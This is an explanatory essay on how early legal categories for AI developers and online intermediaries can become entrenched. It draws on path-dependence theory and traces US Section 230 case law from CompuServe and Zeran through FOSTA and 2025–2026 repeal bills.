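# Early legal classifications of AI developers and whether they lock in

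## What a legal category decides, and what it means for one to lock in

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually govern defined classes rather than "AI companies" as a single group. These classes include those who develop a system, use one at work, train a model above a certain size, or merely carry content that other people made. A legal classification is a legislature's or court's decision to place a company, model or service in one of these classes, each of which carries its own duties, liabilities and protections. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China wrote most of their AI classes in the first half of the 2020s, while the products were new and changing fast. Some legal classifications turn out to be easy to revise, but others remain in force after the people who made them are gone and their reasons no longer apply.

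### Three companies and a rejected applicant

Suppose one company trains a large language model. A software firm adapts that model into a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A retailer buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. The tool marks down a well-qualified applicant because of her age, and the retailer doesn't call her for an interview.

The first company's product is a foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model learns by self-supervision, which for text means filling in missing words. Its makers train it for no other particular job, but the internal representation of language it acquires supports a wide range of them. The software firm can adapt the model to hiring with some further training (fine-tuning)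 or written instructions, without knowing how the first company built it. The first company need not know that the hiring tool exists. Each of the three firms holds only part of the knowledge that might have prevented the wrong.

Which company is responsible to the applicant depends largely on how the law classifies each one. If a statute places its duties on the "developer" of a hiring system, they could fall on the model company, the software firm or both, depending on whom that word covers. If it places them on the "deployer", the retailer has to check the system and tell applicants about it. The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers and adds a separate set for makers of general-purpose models.

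The liability rule varies too. Under a fault rule, the applicant must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing the rankings for age bias. Under strict product liability, a claimant need only show that a defect in a product caused the harm, however careful the maker was. That rule mostly covers bodily injury and damaged property, so it would help a rejected applicant less than someone poisoned by following a chatbot's medical advice. Immunity ends a claim before anyone examines whether the company took reasonable care. Section 230, the 1996 US rule for online services, shields a company from liability for content that others supplied. A good deal of money therefore depends on whether a court regards an AI company as a carrier of other people's content or as the maker of its own.

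Different regulators would also start with different parts of the case. A workplace discrimination agency would start with the retailer's decision, and a product-safety authority would start with the tool. An office set up to supervise advanced models would start with the model and might have no power over the other two firms. Classification can also determine which legislature can make the rules. When Congress reserves a subject for federal law, US states lose the power to add their own rules, which lawyers call preemption.

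Lawmakers must also choose what a definition measures. Some definitions depend on how a system is used, such as in hiring, and others on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets the threshold for its stricter tier of models at 10^25 operations, and the usual American threshold is 10^26. Wang and colleagues grant that such thresholds are easy to define and measure, but argue that they are often poor proxies for harm and that regulators should target uses and effects. The hiring example supports their argument, because a model's training compute doesn't indicate whether a tool built on it marks down older applicants. Compute makes more sense as a measure when the concern is what the largest models could do in anyone's hands.

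### Path dependence

The idea that an early choice can outlive its reasons came to legal scholarship from economics. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a sequence of changes path-dependent when remote events, including accidents, have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington's mechanics finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and one rival layout's home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

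David's explanation depends on touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the machines employers owned. Retraining people was expensive and becoming more so, while rearranging keys was cheap, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists.

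David and Pierson (2000, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*) both illustrate the process with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The first three draws are all red one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), which leaves four red balls and one blue, a red share of 4/5.

The expected share after ten thousand further draws is still 4/5. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw makes the red share (r+1)/(n+1) with probability r/n, and r/(n+1) otherwise. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is r/n. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) gives the general result that a colour's share does not change in expectation, and that in any single run it converges to some limit.

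If the same three red draws come when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, red has 53 of the 103 balls, and its expected long-run share is about 51.5 percent. That is an increase of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 30 when the draws come early.

These figures are averages over many runs. The theorem in *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) shows that the final shares across runs follow a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. An early lead is a strong advantage but not a guarantee, since blue still finishes with a majority in one run out of sixteen after the three early reds, and in nearly two out of five after the three late ones.

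In this simple urn, neither colour ever excludes the other. David points to a generalised version, with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour's share is certain to approach 100 percent, though nobody can predict which. Law probably resembles that version more closely, because a jurisdiction usually has only one definition in force for a given purpose.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how such a takeover can happen even when each person chooses sensibly. The working paper that preceded it, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the clearest arithmetic. Adopters arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose someone who prefers B would get b from B and a smaller amount,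 a, from A, plus s for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. They will choose A anyway once it leads by more than (b − a)/s adopters. From then on every newcomer chooses A, whatever their taste, and its lead can only grow.

Pierson applied the argument to politics. Used loosely, path dependence means only that history matters. Pierson reserves the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes it harder to change course, and argues that politics is more prone to these than markets are. Governments lack the price signals that would reveal a failing policy. Officials who change course take the political damage now, while the benefits go to their successors. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Drafters also deliberately make rules hard to undo, because their rivals may soon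 hold office. Pierson does allow that a government can counter these forces by moving everyone at once, as Britain's did in going metric. This works best where the obstacle is coordination and switching is otherwise easy.

### How a legal category hardens

Precedent gives law a source of persistence that keyboards lack. Hathaway (2001), in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that the common-law duty to follow earlier decisions makes the whole system path-dependent, since each ruling makes it more likely that the next will take the same form. The order in which questions reach the courts also matters. If the first appeal about a chatbot involves a search engine with a chat window attached, the judges may apply the law of intermediaries, and a later court with a quite different product will start from their reasoning. Hathaway suggests that courts consider loosening the rule of precedent where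 path dependence looks especially harmful. Courts in much of Europe and in China are not formally bound by earlier rulings to the same degree, but habits of interpretation can become entrenched there too. Schröter (2024), in *Pfadabhängigkeit und Recht*, uses path dependence to explain how such informal structures form in law.

Companies also spend money on compliance. Once a statute distinguishes developers from deployers, the software firm and the retailer use those terms in contracts that divide the testing between them, and they hire auditors and train staff accordingly. Pierson stresses that this spending differs from what economists call sunk costs, which a rational chooser should ignore. It keeps paying off for as long as the rule stands, and a new rule would require companies to spend again. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) similarly compares the codes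 through which an organisation communicates to durable capital equipment.

A category also gives those who benefit from it a reason to defend it. Firms that fall just under a threshold or are covered by an immunity know what they would lose if the category changed, and they are few enough to organise. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, are numerous and scattered, each has little to gain from lobbying, and most will never learn why they were rejected. Pierson adds that a group with an early advantage can use political authority to rewrite the rules in its favour, turning a small difference in resources into a large one.

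Legislatures also copy one another, much as railways did. According to *Path Dependence*, an entry on the economic history site EH.net, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers favoured another. Arthur's formula can be applied to states that value uniformity. If a state rates its own definition of a developer six points above a rival one, and each other state using a definition adds two points to it because companies can then follow one set of rules across borders, the state will choose the rival once it has a lead of four states. These numbers are invented, and the evidence from real statutes is mixed. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of the US state laws that created limited liability companies. The states converged strongly, but the first version of a provision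 was not especially likely to become the common one. On this evidence, copying can spread a later and perhaps better draft as readily as an early one.

The last mechanism, and the least visible from outside, is that other laws begin to borrow the definition. A procurement rule or an insurance requirement may apply to "developers" as an earlier act defines them, and anyone who amends that act then either alters the other laws too or has to amend each of them in turn. *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, identifies the number of parts of the law that depend on an approach as the main limit on changing it.

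### Persistence is not yet lock-in

A category may last because it works. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) built their objection on this point in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Some arrangements persist and do no harm. Others look like mistakes in hindsight, although nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis recognise an avoidable error only where people knew, then or now, of a better and feasible alternative and still failed to take it, and they think such errors are rare in markets.

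Their attack on the standard examples of lock-in is effective. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak himself supervised the US Navy study that supposedly proved his keyboard superior to QWERTY. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year head start on VHS but lost because VHS tapes could hold a whole film. They also criticize a numerical example of Arthur's, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. A's payoff rises by one for every ten adopters and B's by three, so the two are equal at 30 adopters, and at 100 A yields 20 where B would have yielded 34. If each adopter considers only the current payoff, everyone chooses A. But an owner of B could pay early adopters to join, and buyers who expect a hundred others to follow would pick B from the outset.

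This argument may carry over only partly to law. Nobody owns a better definition of "developer" or can profit from selling it, and a retailer cannot opt out of a bad definition the way a consumer can decline to buy a bad video recorder. Pierson makes this point at length, and Liebowitz and Margolis largely concede it in their 1998 survey, where they are less confident that law avoids harmful lock-in when it evolves out of earlier law. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, went further and called Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of limited use for studying history.

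A harder disagreement concerns the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if a change would cost more than it gained, staying put is efficient and not a mistake. Pierson answers that this standard is sound for advising a government but doesn't explain well why a country has the rules it has. The two positions are compatible, because a category can be locked in by the cost of leaving it without being a mistake worth correcting now.

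The objection changes what counts as evidence. A definition's age proves little, and so does a legislature's decision to keep it after reviewing it. It would be stronger evidence if lawmakers had a workable alternative in front of them, wanted it, and gave it up because of what the switch would cost or whom it would anger. Even then, it would be hard to say which definition was "better". A typing test can compare two keyboards, but the software firm, the retailer and the applicant would probably rank two definitions of "developer" differently.

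### Change without repeal

Laws can also change a great deal while their wording stays the same. *Beyond Continuity*, a 2005 volume edited by the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, describes several ways this happens. In layering, lawmakers leave an old rule alone and add new ones beside it, until most of the legal effect comes from the new rules. For example, a state might keep its definition of a deployer but pass a separate act on notices to job applicants. The retailer would then have new duties even though its legal category hadn't changed.

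Drift occurs when a rule's effect changes because circumstances change while its text stays the same. A threshold of 10^26 operations may cover a handful of companies in one year and dozens later if training runs grow. If engineers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, a company with an equally capable model can fall below the threshold. Those who like the result need only block an update to keep it.

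Conversion means using an existing rule for a purpose it was not made for. Courts do this when they apply product liability, a doctrine developed for physical goods, to conversational software. The doctrine keeps its name and tests but now covers a new industry.

A category can therefore stay fixed in one respect while it changes in another. The definition, the firms it covers, and the duties that follow from it can each change separately. The statute is enough to show whether the definition has survived. Checking whether the same firms are covered requires a list of companies, and the answer can change without any vote. The duties matter most to the rejected applicant, because the software firm may still be a "developer" ten years later but owe her a line of small print instead of an audit.

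## How US law came to protect online services as intermediaries, 1991–2017

In the early 1990s American law had no category for a company that carried other people's messages over a computer network, so judges borrowed categories from print. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was liable for a libel it printed as though it had written the words itself, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. Online services somewhat resembled both, and two trial courts in New York, ruling within four years of each other, put two similar companies in different categories.

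### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalists, which in April 1990 called a new competitor a "start-up scam". The competitor's owners sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher. The facts of *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.*, decided in the Southern District of New York in 1991, favored CompuServe. An independent firm ran the forum, the publisher uploaded each issue directly, and CompuServe neither saw issues beforehand nor took a share of the newsletter's fees.

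Judge Peter Leisure compared CompuServe to a library and ruled in its favour because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements. Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote in EFF's *The CompuServe Case* (1992) that the decision might become a model for other courts in cases about services where users post freely. He remarked in passing that Prodigy was not such a service.

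Prodigy had at least two million subscribers, marketed itself as a family service and had publicly likened itself to a newspaper. Software screened its bulletin boards for offensive language, and contracted "Board Leaders" could delete messages. When a user of its financial board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy argued that it could not manually review 60,000 messages a day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, accepted that bulletin boards generally resemble bookshops and libraries. But he held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control.

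Together, the two rulings meant that a service ran less risk if it removed nothing than if it tried to remove the worst content. Ain thought the market would solve this problem, since families who wanted a cleaner service could pay enough to cover the extra liability. In late October 1995, Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). By then Congress was already working to override the ruling, which left no time to test Ain's prediction.

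### What Congress wrote

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden offered their amendment on the House floor on 4 August 1995, ten weeks after the ruling in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Cox called that ruling "backward" and spoke approvingly of the CompuServe decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) quotes the committee report on the final bill, in which the drafters named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as a specific purpose. The amendment became law in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act.

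Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", and it also protects those who supply filtering tools. Courts have often applied (c)(1) to material a service removes as well as material it leaves up, so the company does not have to argue that it acted in good faith, as it would under (c)(2).

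The immunity therefore depends on whether someone else provided the content. Paragraph (f)(3) of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. The classification applies to each piece of content rather than to a company as a whole, so a newspaper is the content provider of the articles on its website but only an intermediary for a reader's letter on the same site. Disputes about where the immunity ends, now including disputes about chatbots' answers, are largely about the meaning of "development", which is a vaguer word than "creation".

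The term "interactive computer service" covers almost any networked service. Courts have applied it to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, and to internet access companies, libraries and employers. Congress excluded federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law from the immunity, and barred states from imposing liability inconsistent with the section.

Section 230 was part of the Communications Decency Act, which also punished people who sent obscene or harassing material online. Cox and Wyden had presented the section, their amendment, as a way to protect children by freeing companies to filter content. In 1997, within two years of the act's passage, the Supreme Court struck down two of its main prohibitions as unconstitutional. Section 230's immunity remained in force, but judges still had to decide how far it reached.

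### How *Zeran* removed distributor liability

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unidentified user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call a Seattle number and ask for "Ken". The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He complained to AOL the same day. The company promised to remove the posting, but new ones kept appearing, and by 30 April Zeran was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read the message on air, death threats followed, and local police began watching Zeran's house for his safety. Zeran sued AOL a year later, after Section 230 had become law. He argued that once he had warned the company, it had a duty to remove the messages promptly, tell subscribers they were false and screen for repeats.

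In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran's lawyers conceded that a court could no longer treat AOL as a publisher. They argued that AOL was also a distributor, and that distributors had always been liable for libels they knew about. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected this argument for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel, in the first federal appeals court decision on the scope of Section 230(c)(1).

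Wilkinson reasoned that Zeran's negligence claim was in substance a defamation claim, which requires publication. At common law, a company that fails to remove another person's libel also publishes it. A distributor is therefore a kind of publisher, and the notice requirement only sets a different standard of liability for distributors. If "publisher" in (c)(1) includes distributors, the provision bars both publisher and distributor liability. Notice would not change AOL's status either, because a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the posting, as a publisher does.

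Wilkinson then reasoned that liability on notice would force a service to investigate every complaint and reach a quick legal judgment on it. Since it would be liable for leaving a message up but never for taking one down, it would delete whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence those they disliked simply by complaining. A company that screened its boards would also learn of more bad postings and so take on more liability, which was the problem Congress had tried to solve after *Stratton Oakmont*. Finally, Zeran argued that statutes leave the common law alone unless Congress addresses the point directly. Wilkinson replied that Congress had done so by choosing the word "publisher".

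Wilkinson could have read the statute differently. Congress was reacting to a judge who had contrasted "publisher" with "distributor", and it used only the first term. Cox had praised the CompuServe ruling, under which a service that knew of a libel could be liable. On this reading, Section 230 would have put Prodigy in CompuServe's position, free to moderate but potentially liable for libels it knew about. Justice Clarence Thomas argued along these lines in 2020, pointing out that Congress had imposed distributor liability elsewhere in the same act. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, an essay that calls the decision wrong, also objects that Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision meant to encourage screening and blocking. That objection goes too far, because Section 230's findings praise the internet as a forum for political discourse.

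Wilkinson's argument from consequences is stronger than his textual argument. The standard treatise he cited classes distributors as a kind of publisher in defamation law. That may well be correct, but it does not settle what Congress meant by "publisher", because the ruling Congress set out to reverse used the word in a narrower sense.

*Zeran* was a Fourth Circuit decision, so only the federal courts in that region had to follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service, nine other federal appeals courts adopted its reasoning and read (c)(1) broadly between 2000 and 2015. The Seventh Circuit partly rejected the reasoning in 2008 but still barred the claim before it. State courts mostly followed *Zeran* too. In 2001, the Florida Supreme Court applied it to a distributor liability claim in *Doe v. AOL*, a suit over the alleged distribution of child pornography.

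If those nine courts had each chosen between the two readings at random, the chance of all nine choosing *Zeran*'s would have been 1 in 512. Something other than chance led them to agree, but it could as easily have been the quality of the reading as the fact that it came first. Convenience probably helped, because the rule let judges dismiss a case without asking what the company had known. The services' national reach probably helped too, because if one circuit had disagreed, people could have sued there over messages posted anywhere.

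Hathaway's point about the order of cases may apply too. AOL had written none of the messages about Zeran and had removed at least the first. If the earliest appeal had instead concerned a site whose policy was to ignore every complaint, the judges would have had the same statute and the same arguments, but immunity for such a site would have been harder to present as what Congress wanted.

### Where the immunity stops

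*Zeran* settled what happens when a service knows about unlawful content, but left open how much a service could contribute to that content before the law treated it as the service's own. The leading answer came from a case against Roommates.com, a website with about 150,000 active listings that matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one. The site required every subscriber to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and to choose from menus the kinds of people they would accept. It used the answers to filter searches and email alerts, so a gay man received no notice of rooms whose owners had excluded gay men. Two fair housing groups sued under federal and California housing discrimination laws.

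In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), an en banc panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges held that the site had no immunity for the questions it had written itself, the profiles it built from compulsory answers, or the searches and alerts that used them. It remained immune for what subscribers wrote in an optional, open-ended box.

To reach that result, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski had to define "development". If the word covered any improvement to content, every search engine would be a developer and the immunity would disappear. If it covered only content the website itself created, the statutory words "in part" would be meaningless. He settled on a middle test, under which a service develops unlawful content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A drop-down menu asking when a tenant can move in adds nothing illegal, but one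 asking whether a landlord will accept lesbians may. An ordinary search engine stays protected because it doesn't apply unlawful criteria to its results. The dissenting judges argued that providing a form with standard answers was not development. The court left the trial judge to decide whether the site had in fact broken housing law.

The test limits the immunity without disturbing *Zeran*. A company can lose its protection by helping to make a posting unlawful, even if it never reads the posting, but not by merely hosting a posting it knows is unlawful.

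### Conditional rules for copyright and in Europe

In 1998 Congress wrote a separate rule for copyright, Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It is a safe harbour, meaning that it protects companies only if they meet certain conditions. For example, a host must promptly remove infringing material once the copyright owner sends a proper notice. Unlike Section 230, which treats all intermediaries alike, Section 512 has separate classes for conduits that only transmit, services that store temporary copies, hosts and search engines.

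The European Union adopted its E-Commerce Directive in 2000. It defines three classes of service, none specifically for search engines. A "mere conduit" transmits information without starting the transmission, choosing who receives it or altering its contents. "Caching" covers automatic, temporary copies that make transmission more efficient. "Hosting" covers the storage of users' content. The directive protects a host only while it has no actual knowledge of illegal material, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require any of these services to monitor everything they carry. Unlike the American copyright rule, the directive applies to all kinds of illegal content, including defamation. China wrote its own conditional safe harbours from 2006.

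Suppose someone posts a video that uses a pop song without permission and falsely accuses a neighbour of theft. The record label and the neighbour each write to the video site to complain. In the United States, the site must act on the label's letter to keep its safe harbour, but it can ignore the neighbour's. In the EU, it risks liability for ignoring either one. American law therefore classifies the site differently in the two disputes, even though it provides the same service in both.

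Large services have operated under such conditional rules for copyright since 1998, so notice-based liability evidently did not place on them the "impossible burden" that Wilkinson predicted for internet companies. His other prediction, that companies would delete too much, is better supported. A service earns very little from one more user and a legal defence is expensive, so removing material is almost always cheaper than defending it, even when the complaint is baseless. On this evidence, notice rules make it easier to suppress lawful speech.

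### What made the rule hard to change

Courts gave Section 230 most of its shape, so precedent is the first mechanism to test. *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (Ardia 2010) collected the 184 decisions that American courts issued in the statute's first thirteen years. Judges found at least one claim barred in 59.8 percent of them (60.3 percent excluding rulings that higher courts reversed). More than a third of the claims survived. The share of decisions barring a claim varied widely in the early years, from 100 percent in 1997 to 25 percent in 1999, but showed no trend over the whole period. Federal courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, found a claim barred in only 30 percent of their decisions. Ardia thought judges applied the statute haphazardly and found that they often skipped threshold questions.

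If each ruling for a defendant had made the next one likelier, defendants' success rate should have climbed, but in Ardia's figures it stayed level. The rate can hold steady even as the rule gets firmer, though, because lawyers who know that a plain notice claim like Zeran's will fail stop bringing it and bring cases nearer the boundary. Ardia's figures therefore don't settle whether the rulings reinforced one another. Later rulings are better evidence that they did. When the Fourth Circuit itself read "publisher" more narrowly in 2022, a federal trial court and a state appeals court in California declined to follow it because they regarded the broader reading as settled in their own jurisdictions.

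Companies rely on a duty by spending money to comply with it, and on an immunity by building businesses that would cost much more to run without it. In these businesses, users publish first and the company checks later, if at all. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, quotes estimates from a start-up advocacy group that a motion to dismiss usually costs between $15,000 and $40,000, while a case that goes through discovery and trial can cost hundreds of thousands. Even a motion to dismiss is slow, as Ardia found that courts took nearly a year on average to rule on a Section 230 defence.

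The Internet Association (2020), a trade body for internet companies, reviewed court decisions and found that Section 230 immunity was the main basis for only 42 percent of them. Other suits failed because the underlying claim was flawed or the plaintiff had too few facts. The association was defending the immunity and had reason to show that it is not a blanket protection, but the figure also suggests that companies would have won many of these cases without it, though more slowly and at greater cost.

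The firms that benefit have defended the rule openly. Amazon, AOL, eBay, Google and Yahoo! all filed in support of Roommates.com, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2007), an opinion the full panel later replaced. They conceded that a site might be liable for a question that was itself unlawful. European firms appear to have similar interests under a weaker rule. Hillary Brill, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2026, describes technology companies making urgent calls to regulators when members of the European Parliament tried to widen platform liability through laws on payments and customs. European Commission officials also opposed the attempt.

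Large companies lobby to keep the immunity, but they may not be the ones who need it most. Goldman (2020), in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, stresses that many smaller users rely on it, including universities, newspapers, bloggers and volunteers who run mailing lists. He expects reform to hurt them and entrench the incumbents, who can pay for lawyers. If he is right, the rule's best-organised defenders are also the most able to survive its repeal, and entrenched beneficiaries explain less of its persistence than they seem to.

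Other legislation hardly copied Section 230 at first. Congress chose a conditional rule for copyright two years later, and the EU chose one for all kinds of content two years after that. The clearest export of Section 230 is Article 19.17 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020. It stops the three governments from treating an interactive computer service as an information content provider when they decide who is liable for harm from other people's information. The negotiators took both defined terms from the 1996 statute. If Congress abolished the immunity outright, it would now risk a dispute with Canada and Mexico. The treaty may therefore make the American rule harder to abandon, but it came more than twenty years after *Zeran* and cannot explain how the rule became fixed.

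### Benefits, victims and the reason it lasted

Claims about the economic benefits are often grand. Goldman (2019) cites an article by David Post whose title credits two members of Congress with helping to create "a trillion or so dollars" of value. That figure loosely describes the size of the American internet industry, not how much of the industry would have existed under another rule.

In 2019 Mike Masnick, a long-standing defender of Section 230, compared start-ups in social media with those in digital music, where the DMCA's conditional rule governs. Inserra reports that he found 28 percent of the social media start-ups succeeded, against a little under 8 percent of the music start-ups. But a music service also typically has to license its catalogue from a few powerful rights holders, which would cause many young companies to fail under any law. The comparison is therefore consistent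 with a benefit from immunity but does not measure one.

The immunity also left some seriously injured people with no claim against the companies. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit rejected a suit on behalf of a girl who was sexually assaulted by an older teenager she had met through the social network MySpace. She argued that the site lacked basic safety measures, but the judges treated this as another way of blaming MySpace for publishing users' messages. In 2016 the First Circuit barred claims under sex trafficking statutes against Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried advertisements for trafficked minors. Some judges who ruled for Backpage said they regretted the result. Later courts found that the site had rewritten advertisements itself, which took it outside the immunity.

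Supporters reply that victims can still sue whoever wrote the words. Ardia found that most plaintiffs in his cases identified and sued the source. Few of them won, but their success rate was in line with that of other defamation and tort plaintiffs. The reply is weaker where people post anonymously, as they did for about two thirds of the disputed speech on discussion forums, on dating and matching services and in consumer reviews. Ardia's cases also leave out everyone who never went to court, who are probably those with the least money or no idea whom to sue. Zeran did not sue the person who posted the messages.

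Whether the rule lasted because it was good depends on the part in question. American and European law share the principle that an ordinary host should not be liable for a user's post it knows nothing about. That principle has lasted in two legal systems with different judges, lobbies and attitudes to speech, and the EU kept it when it rewrote its platform law in the 2020s. Its survival in both systems is fair evidence that it works, or at least that nobody has found a tolerable substitute.

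US law is distinctive in keeping services immune even after they are notified of allegedly unlawful content, and the case for entrenchment is stronger for this rule. Congress did not state it explicitly. One appeals panel read it into the statute in 1997, nine other appeals courts followed, and the rule became harder to abandon as companies came to depend on it. It may still be the better rule, because a notice system tempts companies to delete lawful speech. But other legislatures adopted a workable alternative, and Congress itself adopted one for copyright.

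Congress amended Section 230 in 1998, the year after *Zeran* and the same year it passed the DMCA. It added a duty to tell customers about parental controls but left in place the Fourth Circuit's ruling that Section 230 bars distributor liability. Politics probably explains the difference between the two statutes as well as principle does. Film studios and record companies knew what online copying would cost them and could press for a right to have material taken down. People in Zeran's position had no trade association, and most future victims of online defamation did not yet know they would need one.

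## Attempts to change the internet-era categories, 2002–2026

Congress did not change Section 230's immunity for twenty years after the parental-controls amendment of 1998. Critics of the immunity have since won once in Congress and several times in court. Meanwhile the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcasting companies, repeatedly changed its position on whether a company selling internet access is legally a kind of telephone company. Both the immunity and the internet-access classification rest on definitions in a 1996 act, and Congress has never rewritten those definitions.

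### The one amendment that narrowed the immunity

In 2016 the First Circuit held that Backpage was immune and said the remedy was legislation. Congress responded in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The act made it a federal crime to run an interactive computer service with intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. It also added an exception to Section 230 for federal civil suits over sex trafficking and for state prosecutions of equivalent crimes.

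The House passed the bill by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, was one of the two senators who voted against it. The Internet Association had opposed an earlier draft but endorsed the bill in November 2017, after senators softened it. This suggests that organised beneficiaries can affect whether a law is changed, but few politicians wanted to be seen defending Backpage, and the bill might have passed without the endorsement.

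The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined FOSTA's results in June 2021. Prosecutors had used the new offence in one case, because they were already succeeding with older laws. The government had seized Backpage under those laws five days before the President signed FOSTA. One person had sued for damages under the new offence, and a court had dismissed the suit. Sites had also moved abroad, where investigators found it harder to gather evidence.

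Lawful services reacted faster than prosecutors did. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk its other services. Courts read the exception narrowly. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit held that it applies only when a site's own conduct breaks the trafficking statute, so a site that merely ignores trafficking by its users stays immune. FOSTA therefore affected what some companies were willing to host much more than what victims could recover.

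### Bills to repeal the rest

Members of Congress introduced more than twenty bills to amend or repeal Section 230 in the 2019–2020 Congress, and many more after that. FOSTA is still the only law that has narrowed the immunity.

One reason is that the critics want opposite things. In December 2025 Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a sunset clause to force Congress to reform the law. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, 2025) presents the bill as a way to curb censorship by large technology companies, which in her view remove too much. The same week, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a repeal bill with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Durbin complained that companies do too little to stop the exploitation of children (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin,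 Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). Experts quoted by The Washington Times (2026) warned that without the immunity, platforms would either over-censor or stop moderating, roughly the choice that Prodigy and CompuServe faced in 1995.

The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), the Graham and Durbin bill, would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. It had five Republican and five Democratic sponsors, and Graham spoke of "wide and deep bipartisan support" (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online*, 2025). According to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*, which tracks the bill, it received no committee vote or other action after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

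Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the ten sponsors, put the same repeal into a much larger AI bill that she drafted in March 2026, usually called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The repeal takes one sentence. Ten paragraphs of consequential amendments follow, because other federal laws refer to Section 230 or borrow its terms, including laws on trademarks, internet gambling, controlled drugs, judges' privacy and interstate shipments of alcohol.

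This borrowing of definitions makes a category awkward to remove, but here it seems to be a small obstacle. Blackburn's draft deals with it in about five widely spaced pages, mostly by moving the definition of "interactive computer service" into Section 223 of the same act and redirecting the cross-references there. The category would therefore remain in law after the protection Congress wrote it for was gone. The draft even uses the old term to define an AI chatbot.

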